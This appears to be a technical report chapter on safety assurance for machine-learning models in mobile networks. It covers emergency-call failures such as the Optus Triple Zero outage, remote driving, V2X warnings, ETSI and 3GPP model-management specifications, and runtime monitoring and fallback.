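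5GAA calls this arrangement an open channel. In a closed channel, engineers have to design and validate every part of the network under IEC 61508 and related standards, which 5GAA considers very difficult for a mobile network.

Suppose a controller sends commands to ten robot arms by radio. Peserico, Morato and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Safety Networks and Protocols in the Industrial Internet of Things Era*, describe the usual errors and the defences against them:

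- **Corruption.** Each message includes a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The arm repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ.
- **Loss.** The controller numbers its messages, so a missing number reveals a missing message.
- **Delay.** A timestamp shows when a message is too old.
- **Silence.** If the controller doesn't contact an arm within a set time, a watchdog timer puts the arm into its safe state, and it stops.

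The speed of the network still matters. The controller contacts the arms in turn, and contacting arm $i$ takes time $T_i$. In the worst case, it needs one full round to learn of a fault and another to tell all the arms to stop:

$$T_{\text{reaction}} = 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i$$

With ten arms and 20 milliseconds for each, the reaction takes up to 400 milliseconds. If one arm has also stopped responding, the controller has to wait for that arm's timeout, and a 500-millisecond timeout raises the total to 880 milliseconds. An arm moving at one metre per second would travel almost 90 centimetres in that time, so people have to stay farther away than that.

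A few errors will pass every check. IEC 61508 recommends that communication contribute no more than 1% of a safety function's dangerous failures. At safety integrity level 3, Peserico and colleagues put the limit at less than one undetected error per billion hours.

With these defences, a network can be unreliable without being dangerous. Suppose each arm receives ten messages a second and stops after losing three in a row. If the network loses 1% of messages, each independently of the others, an arm stops about once every 28 hours. If the operator installs a new load-balancing model and losses rise to 3%, an arm stops about once an hour. The factory loses production, but nobody gets hurt, so the operator's model needs no safety requirement.

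The argument depends on the arm being safe when it stops. It does not work for a service whose absence is the harm.

### Emergency calls

A phone can detect that an emergency call has failed, but it has no safe state. It can only try again or look for another network.

On 18 September 2025, callers in several parts of Australia could not reach the emergency number, Triple Zero, through the operator Optus. Human errors in a firewall upgrade caused the failure, not ML. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions. Nokia then chose and approved a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists mistakes from Kerry Schott's independent review, including engineers missing planning meetings and a work plan that did not clearly include redirecting the calls.

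During an Optus outage, ordinary calls took another path through the network, but emergency calls did not. The outage lasted almost 14 hours and affected 605 callers, according to RNZ. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that about three quarters of the emergency calls failed. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links two deaths to calls that did not connect.

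iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus's measurements looked normal after the upgrade and that the company did not specifically monitor emergency calls. According to Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*, the two companies took about 13 hours to realise there was a problem. There were 605 emergency calls in 14 hours, or one every 83 seconds on average, and three quarters of them failed. A separate count of emergency calls would probably have revealed the problem within minutes, or a little later during the quietest part of the night.

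When a phone's own network cannot carry an emergency call, the phone should connect to another operator's network as a backup, which engineers call camping on. According to TelSoc's *News and Events*, the Schott review found that this backup also failed for some callers because their phones did not connect, and the review called for an urgent investigation.

A tower that still transmits but cannot connect calls can be worse than one that is off, because phones may stay connected to it instead of looking for another network. Operators therefore turn off their towers' signals during some disruptions, a practice known as wilting. In an earlier Optus outage, in 2023, some 3G towers failed to wilt, and the Australian Government blamed this for most of the disruption to emergency calls.

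The Australian regulator, ACMA, says carriers must ensure that emergency calls get through at all times. Availability is a safety requirement for this service, and any model that can interrupt the service is a safety matter.

#### How a model could cause the same failure

In a hypothetical case, an operator trains a model to save energy by switching off equipment in quiet periods, provided that at least 99.9% of calls connect.

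1. Shortly after midnight, the model predicts low demand in one region and switches off some equipment there. Ordinary calls take another path.
2. Emergency calls from the region still need that equipment. Nobody told the model about this, and emergency calls are too rare in its training data for it to have learned the connection.
3. The towers keep transmitting, so many phones stay with the network instead of trying a competitor's.
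4. If one call in 10,000 is an emergency call and all of these fail, the share of calls that connect falls from, say, 99.95% to 99.94%. This is still above the target, so no alarm goes off.

Load balancing could lead to a similar result. A cell that cannot connect calls has few active calls, so a model whose only input is load cannot distinguish it from a working cell with little traffic. The model may then send more phones to the broken cell.

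In both cases the model does what its developers asked, and the mistake is in the requirement. The operator can set a separate limit for failed emergency calls. If engineers know which equipment is on the emergency path, the operator can also write a conventional rule that stops the model from switching any of it off.

### Remote driving

In direct remote driving, a person in a control centre steers, accelerates and brakes the car over the network. In indirect remote driving, the car drives itself and alerts a person only when it cannot resolve a situation. The person might then allow it to cross a footpath to get around a blocked road.

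5GAA applied the early steps of ISO 26262 to both direct and indirect control. It rated an accident caused by a wrong or late command as QM if the car's own sensors can check the command, and as ASIL D if they cannot. It concluded that direct control needs a system designed to ASIL D, while a lower grade should be acceptable for indirect control.

The black channel solves part of the problem. The car measures the time since the last command, slows down after one limit and, after a longer one, uses its own sensors to make a safe stop. With a first limit of 300 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres before it reacts.

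However, a stationary car can also be a hazard. In one of 5GAA's examples, a car receives no commands, stays in a dangerous place and is hit by a driver who cannot react in time. Stopping is usually safe in a car park, but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Remote driving can therefore rely on the black channel only where the car can always reach a safe place to stop without help from the network, and the ODD has to reflect this.

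The number of cars that stop at the same time also matters. If an update to a load-balancing model disrupted connections across a city, every remotely driven car there could stop and block ambulances. A safety analysis of a single car would not reveal this risk.

5GAA accepts that operators will not build their networks to an ASIL, for technical and commercial reasons, but says they still have to keep outages rare for remote driving. It also found that networks recover from failures too slowly for uses that tolerate little delay. ETSI notes that operators can give transport messages priority when the network is busy and shorten the interruption when a car switches to another operator, for instance at a border. These features are optional, and operators have to activate and pay for them.

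### Warnings between vehicles and the roadside

A watchdog timer can detect a lost connection only if messages are expected at regular intervals. In the European V2X system, cars regularly send status messages with their position and speed, so a receiver can notice when they stop. But cars send hazard warnings only when there is a hazard. If a car receives no warning, the road may be clear or the connection may have failed.

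5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) stresses the difference between having no information about an area and knowing that it is clear. It also points out that messages sent at a known rate let the receiver check whether the connection still works.

Regular status messages from cars put a heavy load on mobile networks, so ETSI proposes letting cars send them less often than once a second unless this causes a safety concern. A car could then send a new message only when its real position differs too much from the position that others would predict. But a receiver that gets no message can't tell whether the other car is moving as predicted or has lost its connection. An occasional message at a fixed interval would let the receiver tell the difference while adding little load to the network.

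5GAA studied emergency brake warnings, which cars send directly to each other without using the mobile network. It rated a missing warning between QM and ASIL B. It considered a false warning more serious, because the receiving car may brake hard and be hit from behind, and rated it at least ASIL B if the driver brakes and at least ASIL C if the car can brake by itself.

When warnings do use the mobile network, the operator's models mainly affect whether and when they arrive. According to 5GAA, the counters, timestamps, sender identifiers and signatures in V2X messages can detect every type of communication fault that ISO 26262 covers. A load-balancing model is therefore unlikely to create a false warning. The model becomes a safety matter if cars or drivers start to rely on warnings, for example if a car drives faster in fog because it has not received one.

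A trained model at the roadside can introduce errors that none of these checks can detect. If a camera system mistakes a traffic cone for a road worker, it sends a false warning that is correctly signed and on time.

### Who has to supply the evidence?

ISO/PAS 8800 covers a car's interactions with AI in outside equipment, but not the development of that equipment. If a car brakes in response to a warning from a roadside camera system, the carmaker therefore needs evidence about the system that only its operator or supplier has.

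5GAA lists what a receiver would need to know about a sender, including what its sensors can detect, where their blind spots are, what its operational design domain (ODD) is and what the sender uses the data for. A sensor for adaptive cruise control, for instance, points straight ahead and may have blind spots that make its data unsuitable for lane keeping.

5GAA considers it unrealistic to send all of this with every message. The amount of data would be too large, and some of it could reveal who is driving or how a competitor's system works. Senders may also not want to be liable for it. One proposal is for the authority that approves a vehicle to check the sender's properties once and issue a certificate, which the vehicle then sends to others. This would require many companies and authorities to agree on common rules. The proposal is also designed for vehicles, and a mobile network does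 not go through vehicle approval.

5GAA believes that responsibility for an action should stay as close as possible to the side that performs it. This makes sense for braking, since the carmaker can program the car to confirm a warning with its own sensors. However, a car that waits for confirmation loses much of the benefit of a warning about something around a corner.

For load-balancing and energy-saving models, the most useful evidence would be a record of how long connections fail, by road and time of day, and notice before the operator changes a model. A carmaker could demand both in a contract. Emergency calls have no carmaker to make the safety argument, so the operator, which runs both the service and the model, should supply the evidence itself.

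### What the ETSI security documents cover

ETSI has published requirements for AI, but they concern security. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European Standard for AI in any industry. It covers the whole life of a system, from design to disposal. (National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.)

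The table compares its main provisions with what an assessor would need for the energy-saving model in the hypothetical case.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") | Also needed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Document the origin and use of public data; protect sensitive data from unauthorised access; check and clean the data | Record the source and the date of collection | Evidence that the data cover emergency calls |
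| Testing | Test released models as part of a security assessment; the operator also tests before deployment | Use independent testers for security tests | A limit for failed emergency calls, and results that meet it |
| Updates | Tell users before updating a model | Repeat security tests after a major update | New tests of emergency calls |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Look for drift, poisoned data and changes in performance that could affect security | A separate count of emergency calls, with an alarm |

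The provision closest to functional safety requires AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. An operator could use it to justify testing what happens when the energy-saving model fails. But ETSI doesn't set a pass mark for such a test, and the provision doesn't address a model that works as designed and still switches off the wrong equipment.

The other document, ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (TR 104 051, 2025), deals specifically with networks. It is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements. It describes how operators prepare data and train, evaluate and distribute models, and it lists load balancing and self-repairing networks among the uses of ML. It also covers attacks on these uses and ways to limit the damage. ETSI says that a separate test bed may be needed for training and evaluating new models because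 networks are critical infrastructure. A test bed would also help with safety if the tests included emergency calls.

Safety depends on security. An attacker who poisons the training data could make a busy region look quiet, and the energy-saving model would then switch off equipment that people need. Protecting the data makes this attack harder.

But the hypothetical model could ignore emergency calls without any attacker, even if its data were authentic, every source was on record and there had been no unauthorised access. EN 304 223 also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let an operator check that it has received the genuine model, but a genuine model that ignores emergency calls would pass this check.

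A secure choice can reduce availability. TR 104 051 describes sending models to phones over the control plane, the part of the network that sets up and manages connections. This route has strong protection against tampering, but ETSI warns that large models could interfere with the control plane's main function. Some callers might then be unable to connect, even if every phone received an authentic model.

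## Training and deploying models under the 3GPP management specification

Nobody had tampered with the energy-saving model in the hypothetical case. It cut off emergency calls because of how it was trained, so an assessor would next look at the rules for training and deploying models in mobile networks. 3GPP, the partnership that standardises mobile networks worldwide, publishes its specifications in numbered releases. According to *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025), 3GPP began to include ML in Release 17.

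3GPP's specification for managing ML models is TS 28.105. ETSI republishes 3GPP's work, and the Release 19 text of October 2025 appears in ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). (Later versions exist. In 2026 a contributor to 3GPP's code repository, ruiyue, in *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19*, updated the interface file to version 19.5.0.)

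The specification describes each step as an exchange between a producer, which provides a service such as training, and a consumer, which requests it. The consumer can be an operator or another function in the network. Suppose an operator has 200 radio cells and wants a model that predicts, an hour ahead, which cells it can switch off. The operator's management system is the consumer, and training software from an equipment vendor is the producer. The model goes through training (which includes validation), testing, emulation, deployment to the base stations, and inference, which means using the model.

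### The training request

The operator's system creates a training request that specifies the type of task, the conditions in which the model will run and the performance the operator expects. The request can also list suggested sources of training data.

The operator expresses the expected performance as a metric, such as accuracy, and a score from 0 to 100. 3GPP defines the score as performance on the training data, from which the model has already learned the right answers. A model that scores 99% on its training data and 90% on new data would satisfy a request for 95%. Every producer has to support the expected performance field, but the operator may leave it empty.

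The field for the expected conditions is the closest counterpart to an operational design domain (ODD). 3GPP's example is a model for a city business district where people move at no more than 30 km/h. But the data type for these conditions has only two fields, one for the network entities that will use the model and one for those that supply its data. The operator can name its 200 cells but has no standard field for storms, football matches or the 30 km/h limit.

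ETSI's text also warns that the available models may not have been trained the way a consumer expects. The management system must therefore let consumers look up the context in which a producer trained each model. An operator could discover, for example, that all of a model's training data came from city base stations.

### Who chooses the training data

If the producer accepts the request, it decides when to start and which data to use. It may use none, some or all of the data the operator suggested, and may add other data, such as traffic measurements, alarms and records of lost connections.

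The producer has good reason to be free to reject the records an operator suggests, because the data largely determine how well the model works and those records might be incomplete or unsuitable. But an operator that has carefully collected records of emergency calls can't be sure the producer will train on them.

The training report identifies only some of the data used to train the model. It has a field for the addresses of the operator's data that the producer used, and a yes-or-no field for whether the producer used new data. 3GPP makes the list of addresses mandatory under a condition but doesn't state the condition. The report has no field to describe data the producer added, although the model's training context can list the entities that supplied that data.

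The operator learns even less when the producer trains a model from the "knowledge" of another model. This knowledge could be a table of recommended outputs for given inputs. In 3GPP's example, a model that manages moving phones by day helps to train one for the night. The owner of the daytime model doesn't have to reveal the model. If the operator names such knowledge in a training request, it can't also suggest training data in that request, such as its emergency call records. It also can't check whether the original model's training data included such records.

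### Errors in the data

3GPP lists three kinds of data error: imprecise measurements, missing values and late records. It also explains why training on error-free data can produce a fragile model. Suppose the energy-saving model receives both the number of connected phones and the amount of data they use. If both are always correct in training, the model may learn to rely on the phone count alone. If a base station later fails to report the count, the model may treat the cell as empty and switch it off, even though the data traffic shows that people are using it.

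According to TS 28.105, the training function "should attempt to identify errors in the input data". This recommendation is weak because a producer that looks for errors and finds none has followed it. 3GPP also recommends telling the consumer if a model was trained on faulty data.

The firm requirements concern a data quality score, which runs from 0 (unusable) to 100. A training function must be able to request a score for the measurements it receives, and an operator must be able to supply one for the data it suggests, although the matching field in the training request is optional. 3GPP sets no formula or minimum for the score, so two vendors could rate the same measurements at 60 and 90, and both could train on them.

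### Reports on usefulness and statistics

3GPP recommends that an operator be able to ask how useful different parts of the data were for training, because collecting and processing unnecessary data is expensive. Usefulness is measured by how much each part contributes to the model's accuracy.

This measure can make the most important records look almost useless. The 200 cells produce 1,752,000 hourly records in a year. Suppose 2,000 of them cover hours when a cell carried an emergency call that no other cell could have carried. A model that wrongly switched the cell off in all 2,000 cases would lose only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A usefulness report could therefore rank these records near the bottom, and the producer might leave them out next time.

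3GPP says training data should be as uniform and representative as possible, with outliers treated appropriately. The training request has two optional yes-or-no fields for this.

One field is used to request uniform data, for example an equal number of samples from each geographical area. Uniform data are usually not representative. If 180 of the operator's cells are in a city and 20 are in the countryside, uniform data contain as many rural samples as urban ones, although only a tenth of the cells are rural. The extra rural samples can be helpful, because a rural cell may have no neighbour to take over its calls. But they also change the model's score, so the operator has to know which kind of data the score is based on. A model that is right 98% of the time in the city and 88% in the countryside scores 93% on uniform data and 97% across the real network.

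The other field concerns values at the extremes of the range. Under its definition, training should "consider or disregard" them, but the definition doesn't specify whether "true" means keeping or removing them. The difference matters for safety because a producer that removed the busiest 0.1% of hours would discard about nine hours of data a year for each cell. These might include New Year's Eve and the night of a major storm, when people are more likely to need emergency services.

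Neither field measures how well the data match the network. To measure this, the operator would need something like the comparison of distributions that Stefani and colleagues proposed for aviation, and a separate count of rare cases.

The specification has more specific data fields for federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model on their own data and exchange only the model updates. The consumer can set a minimum number of samples for each site, and the producer can report how the final model performs at each one. An operator could see from such a report that the model works worse in the countryside.

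### Training by trial and error

An energy-saving model can also learn by switching cells off and receiving a reward that depends on the result. ETSI's text warns that such trials in a working network "may result in unsafe operations", so it describes limits on the settings the model may try and on how far network performance may fall.

Release 19 doesn't support models that learn continuously while they control the network, but a training request can still specify a real network as the training environment. All eight requirements for this kind of learning are recommendations, and the limits concern network performance. An operator that wants to protect emergency calls during the trials must itself include them in those limits.

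### Validation and testing

During training, the producer compares the model's scores on the training data and on validation data, and retrains the model if they differ too much. 3GPP notes that the two sets normally come from the same dataset. Validation can therefore help detect a model that has memorised its training data, but not conditions missing from the whole dataset. For example, if the operator collected its data between March and June, both sets will lack winter storms.

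According to 3GPP, the consumer should also know how the producer divided the data between training and validation, to have confidence in the scores. But 3GPP only recommends reporting the validation score and the ratio of training to validation data. The training report must include the score on the training data, while the validation score is optional. The specification defines a field for the ratio but doesn't list it among the report's fields. A producer can therefore conform with a report whose only performance score comes from the training data.

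Testing comes next and uses what car engineers would call verification data. 3GPP requires this data to differ from the training and validation data, but it may still come from the same months and cells, and the same producer may train and test the model. In the BSI example for stop signs, by contrast, people who took no part in development created the verification data.

The standard request gives the consumer little control over the test. It identifies the model and lets the consumer suspend or cancel the work, but has no field for test data or a pass mark. The producer collects and selects the data. 3GPP does describe a consumer that sets performance requirements in advance, and producers must let consumers set a policy for tests that the producer starts.

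The test report is more useful because it contains a score and the address of the detailed results, which include the model's output for each test example. The operator can use these to work out separate results for rural cells, nights or hours with emergency calls. The vendor chooses the format of the detailed results, so the operator should agree with the vendor in advance on one it can read.

### Emulation before deployment

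In emulation, the model runs in an environment that imitates the network. According to 3GPP, this is necessary because the training environment and the real network are not identical, so a well-trained model can still harm the network. Emulation can also show whether the model interferes with other functions. If the emulator included the path that emergency calls take, the operator would see these calls fail as soon as the model switched off the wrong equipment.

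*AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), a set of slides for a workshop of 3GPP and ETSI, describes emulation as a way to mitigate risks before deployment, but the step is optional. All three requirements for emulation are recommendations, and the specification doesn't define how a consumer starts one.

It makes sense not to require emulation for every model. A realistic copy of a network is expensive, and a model that only produces a monthly traffic forecast for planners can do little immediate harm. But 3GPP doesn't distinguish between such a model and one that can switch off a cell, so both may skip emulation.

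### Loading the model and switching it on

The operator can request that the producer load the model into the base stations, or it can set a policy under which the producer loads models without a request. The policy has one threshold for the new model and another for the model in use, and 3GPP allows the producer to load the new model only when all the conditions are met. For example, the producer might load a new model only if it scores at least 95% in testing and the current one has fallen below 90%.

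This is the strongest safeguard in the process, but an average score would again hide errors in the 2,000 hours with irreplaceable emergency calls. The operator needs a separate threshold for those hours, and the producer can apply it only if it measures performance in those hours separately.

Operators can also switch the model on in stages. They give the producer an ordered list of cells, areas or time windows, and the producer extends the model's use from one to the next as long as the policy allows it. An operator could start with ten city cells whose neighbours can take over their calls and leave the rural cells until last.

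Once the model is in use, the producer reports each output and its time. An optional part of the report lists the network functions, areas and performance measures that an output might affect. Operators can use this information to monitor the model and decide whether to switch it off.

### What the requirements cover

The requirement tables for these steps contain 73 entries.

| Step | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
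|---|---|---|
| Training, including validation | 20 | 37 |
| Testing | 4 | 3 |
| Emulation | 0 | 3 |
| Deployment | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 45 |

All 28 requirements specify what the management system or the producer must be able to do. For instance, a testing producer must be able to test a model when an authorised consumer asks. A vendor that offers this service meets the requirement even if no operator uses it or every model tested fails.

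The requirement tables and attribute definitions in TS 28.105 set no criterion for representative data, no minimum performance and no duty to analyse hazards. The list of possible effects in the inference report comes closest to a hazard analysis, but it is optional, it describes effects on the network, not people, and the producer creates it only after the model has started running.

3GPP also declares the algorithm proprietary and standardises only a "manageable representation" of the model, with details such as its version, purpose and training context. An assessor can identify which model a base station is running but can't use the specification to demand access to the model's inner workings.

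3GPP's preparatory study for Release 18 examined "trustworthiness" as a capability for every phase, including the trustworthiness of data and training, according to Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje, who helped to lead or write the work. The Release 19 requirement tables have no entry under that name, but they include a recommendation that producers be able to explain a model's outputs.

### Why 3GPP leaves the targets open

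3GPP's defenders can reply that the specification is meant to give mobile operators, who often buy equipment from several vendors, a single way to manage all of it. With TS 28.105, an operator can send the same kind of training request to two vendors and read both reports with the same software. This works only if the specification is general enough for both vendors to implement.

Yao and colleagues give another reason for keeping models closed. Running one vendor's model in another vendor's equipment could expose details of the algorithm, create security risks and let competitors reconstruct the model. The three authors work for Intel, NEC and Nokia, which have a commercial interest in protecting their technology, but the security concern is reasonable.

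As with ISO/PAS 8800, the uses are too varied for a single performance target. An accuracy of 95% might be excellent for predicting traffic but unacceptable for deciding whether a remote village keeps its only cell. The operator knows which cells have no backup, so it is better placed to set the limits and write them into its contract with the vendor.

This is a convincing argument against universal numbers, but a weaker one for making so much of the reporting optional. A vendor doesn't have to reveal its algorithm to report the validation score, the ratio of the datasets and the origin of the data it added. These reports would also make contracts easier to enforce, because every operator could ask for the same information.

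Leaving targets to the consumer also requires the consumer to know what to ask for. ETSI's text acknowledges that some consumers can't choose suitable metrics. They may instead describe the behaviour they want, such as "high reliability" (Al-Kanani and Yao's example), and the producer translates this into metrics. The vendor would then be choosing the standard by which the operator judges its model. If the vendor interpreted "high reliability" as high average accuracy, the operator might never notice that nobody had measured performance on emergency calls.

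Release 20 is unlikely to change this division of responsibility. The plans Al-Kanani and Yao presented in July 2025 cover models' energy consumption, the delivery of models to phones and support for estimating a phone's position. Position estimates could affect safety if emergency services use them to find callers. The study was still in progress in February 2026, when NEC's *Discussion on management support for Two-sided AI/ML Model training* (2026) asked the working group to agree on how to interpret the study's scope.

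### The O-RAN and ITU-T workflows

The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and vendors that specifies open interfaces for radio networks, describes its own ML workflow. It is stricter than 3GPP's in one respect, the principle that operators should not deploy a completely untrained model. It recommends some training on stored data even for models that learn by trial and error. It also specifies which controllers do the work. One handles decisions that can take longer than a second, such as switching cells off for the night, and another handles faster ones.

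The ITU's standardisation sector, ITU-T, published *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020*, also known as Y.3172, in 2019. It describes a pipeline that collects and prepares data, runs the model and distributes the output to the parts of the network that act on it. Two elements of this framework would help with the energy-saving model:

- A **sandbox** is an isolated environment where the operator can train, test and evaluate models before they affect the live network. It serves much the same purpose as 3GPP's emulation.
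- A **policy node** applies the operator's rules to the model's output before the network acts on it. The operator could use it for the conventional rule that protects equipment on the emergency path.

### Comparison with ISO/PAS 8800

Neither document sets a minimum accuracy, but a car developer has to derive its own targets from the vehicle's safety requirements, justify them and show that the model meets them. TS 28.105 gives an operator ways to send a target to a vendor and receive the result, but it doesn't require the operator to have a target or to explain where it came from.

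| Step | 3GPP TS 28.105 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Sets no requirement | Starts from the hazard analysis for the vehicle and derives safety requirements for the AI system |
| Setting targets | The consumer can state an expected score on the training data | The team must justify each refined requirement and trace it to its origin |
| Specifying data | The consumer may suggest data; the producer may use none, some or all of them | The team must write dataset requirements that address possible insufficiencies |
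| Checking data | The training function should attempt to find errors | The dataset lifecycle must include safety analysis, verification and validation |
| Testing | The producer must be able to test the model and report a score | Every test case must have pass/fail criteria, and the tests must adequately verify the safety requirements |
| Comparing the test environment with real use | Emulation is optional | The team must identify differences between the development environment and the car's computer and assess their effect on safety |
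| Approving the model | The producer may load a model by itself only if it meets the consumer's conditions | The team needs an assurance argument and an evaluation of it |
| Replacing the model | The consumer can set a minimum improvement in performance | The modified system needs new approval before it returns to operation |

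## Monitoring models in a mobile network and falling back when they fail

An operator running a model in a mobile network has to check whether it still works and decide what to do if it doesn't. 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (TR 38.843, 2024) describes a procedure for doing this with models that help phones and base stations use the radio link between them. As a Technical Report, the study contains no requirements, but 3GPP has since written parts of it into the Release 19 specifications.

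### The control loop

3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a late draft of the study, has separate functions for collecting data, training models, storing them, running them and managing them. Together they form a loop:

1. The phone or the base station measures what actually happened after a prediction.
2. One of them calculates a performance indicator, such as the share of predictions that were right.
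3. The management function compares the indicator with a threshold.
4. It keeps the model, switches to another one, requests retraining or returns to the conventional method. The last of these is the fallback.

The draft left open who makes the decision. The network could decide by itself or at the phone's request. The phone could also decide, either under the network's rules or independently, and it might not report its decision. In that case, the operator could not count how often models fail.

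Release 19 is stricter because, under 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the base station starts the monitoring and makes the decisions, even when the model runs on the phone.

### Predicting the radio channel

A base station with many antennas can send a signal from all of them and adjust each copy so that the waves reinforce each other at the phone. To do this, it needs channel state information (CSI), which describes how distance, buildings and passing vehicles change the signal on its way from each antenna. To provide CSI, the phone measures known reference signals from the base station and reports the result.

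These reports go out of date quickly. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (Huang, Wen and Li, 2025) gives the usual interval between them as 40 to 160 milliseconds. A phone in a car going 30 metres per second moves 1.2 to 4.8 metres in that time. At 2 GHz, radio waves are 15 centimetres long, and the pattern of reflections can change within a fraction of that distance. More frequent reports would help but would use more radio capacity.

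A model can instead predict the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead from recent measurements. Huang and colleagues write that the model can run on the phone or the base station, but 3GPP Release 19 supports only models on the phone.

To check a prediction, the phone measures the channel at about the time the prediction was for. It then compares two lists of antenna settings, the predicted one $\tilde{w}$ and the one that fits the measured channel, $w$. The indicator is the squared generalized cosine similarity (SGCS):

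$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{|\tilde{w}^H w|^2}{\|\tilde{w}\|^2\,\|w\|^2}$$

For real numbers, the numerator is found by multiplying the matching entries, adding the products and squaring the sum. For complex numbers, the $H$ means one list is conjugated first. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

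Suppose the model predicts (1, 0) and the measurement gives (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 0.8² = 0.64. If the phone has one antenna and there is no interference, it receives 64% of the power that perfect settings would deliver.

### Three ways to report the result

Huang and colleagues list three types of monitoring for channel prediction in Release 19. The table assumes one report every 40 milliseconds.

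| Type | What the phone sends | Added signalling per phone | What the base station has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A one-bit flag after *N* bad scores in a row | 25 bits per second | The phone's measurement, calculation and count |
| 2 | The predicted CSI and the measured CSI | Up to about 96,000 bits per second | The phone's measurement |
| 3 | The score | 100 bits per second | The phone's measurement and calculation |

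The figure for type 2 is an upper limit from the draft study, which puts the largest CSI report at just under 3,840 bits. Huang and colleagues expect engineers to use type 2 mainly for debugging. All three types also need extra reference signals, which take up some of the capacity that the model was supposed to save.

For type 3, Huang and colleagues give 8 bits as an example. The table in 3GPP's *Physical layer procedures for data* (2025) ends at index 15, so 4 bits are enough. Most of its steps are 0.05 wide. For example, a score of 0.64 falls into the step from 0.60 to 0.65. This is precise enough to compare with a threshold, which the base station can change without involving the phone.

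A flag indicates to the base station that something is wrong, but not how wrong. If the threshold is 0.80, scores of 0.79 and 0.10 both count as bad. Even using the measured CSI requires trust in the phone, because a phone with a damaged antenna would misreport the channel.

The draft study also notes that CSI reports are not secured at the radio access level, although several slower kinds of report are. An attacker who can forge CSI reports could therefore, in principle, make a failing model appear to work or cause a working one to be switched off.

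### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Waiting for *N* bad scores in a row prevents the network from abandoning a good model because of a single noisy measurement, but it also delays the response to a real failure. If each check is bad with probability $q$, independently of the others, the average number of checks before the flag goes up is

$$E = \frac{1-q^N}{q^N(1-q)}$$

The table gives the average time when the model is checked every 40 milliseconds. For the last column, a model that works well still gets a bad score in 5% of checks.

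| *N* | Failing model, 80% of checks bad | Failing model, half of checks bad | Good model, 5% of checks bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 3 | 0.19 seconds | 0.56 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| 5 | 0.41 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 37 hours |
| 10 | 1.7 seconds | 82 seconds | Over 10,000 years |

With *N* set to 5, which looks like a good compromise, a model that is wrong half the time still goes unnoticed for 2.5 seconds on average, or for 10 seconds if the checks are 160 milliseconds apart. A remotely driven car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds. If the bad predictions also interrupted its commands for 300 milliseconds at a time, the watchdog timer described earlier would slow the car well before the network reacted. The car's safety should therefore depend on the watchdog rather than the network's monitor.

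Real checks are no more independent than neighbouring camera frames, so false flags would be more common than the last column suggests.

Counting accurate predictions, rather than waiting for a run of errors, avoids part of the delay. For models that predict the best beam (the direction in which the base station should concentrate its signal), 3GPP has the phone report how many predictions were accurate over a set number of occasions. If a model is wrong half the time, a count over ten occasions would include about five errors after 0.4 seconds, while a rule that requires ten errors in a row would take 82 seconds on average to detect the same model.

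### Why a network can check its own predictions

A mobile network can compare a channel prediction with the measured channel within milliseconds, and a forecast of the number of phones in a cell with the real number an hour later, without anyone labelling data. A car that has overlooked a pedestrian usually has no such measurement to compare with. Another sensor or a collision may reveal the error, but if the pedestrian stays on the pavement, it goes undetected.

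Some network models are hard to monitor because their actions remove the data needed to check their predictions. If an energy-saving model predicts that a cell will be empty and switches it off, the network can no longer count the calls that people there would have made through it, and phones left without any signal can't report the problem. The operator could leave on a few randomly chosen cells that the model would have switched off and count their calls, which would use some extra electricity.

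Position estimates are also hard to check, because the network doesn't normally know where a phone really is. The draft study describes using reference devices at known locations, as well as methods that don't need true positions, such as watching for changes in the model's inputs.

Monitoring inputs can also provide an early warning for other models. Huang and colleagues say that 3GPP has concentrated on checking outputs, although a change in the inputs can show that conditions are moving away from the training data. They suggest using the same input statistics to find a better stored model. For example, if the inputs look like those from a fast train, the network could select a model trained on data from fast trains.

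### What the fallback costs

When a model fails, a mobile network can often return to the conventional method, because base stations still need it to serve phones that don't support these models. A 2025 draft list of phone features from 3GPP marks the framework for running them on phones as optional. If a channel predictor fails, the phone can go back to ordinary CSI reports. A car whose pedestrian detector fails has no conventionally programmed detector to take over, so it has to slow down, stop or hand control to a driver.

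For the energy-saving model, the fallback is to leave all the cells on. This wastes electricity but doesn't cut off any calls.

Other fallbacks are much worse than the model they replace. In the draft study's simulations of a cluttered factory, positioning models placed 90% of devices within one metre of their true position, while the conventional method had an error of over 15 metres. A robot that relies on one-metre accuracy to stay away from people can't continue at the same speed after a fallback, so the network has to send it a warning that the accuracy has changed. The robot also needs a safe reaction that doesn't depend on the network.

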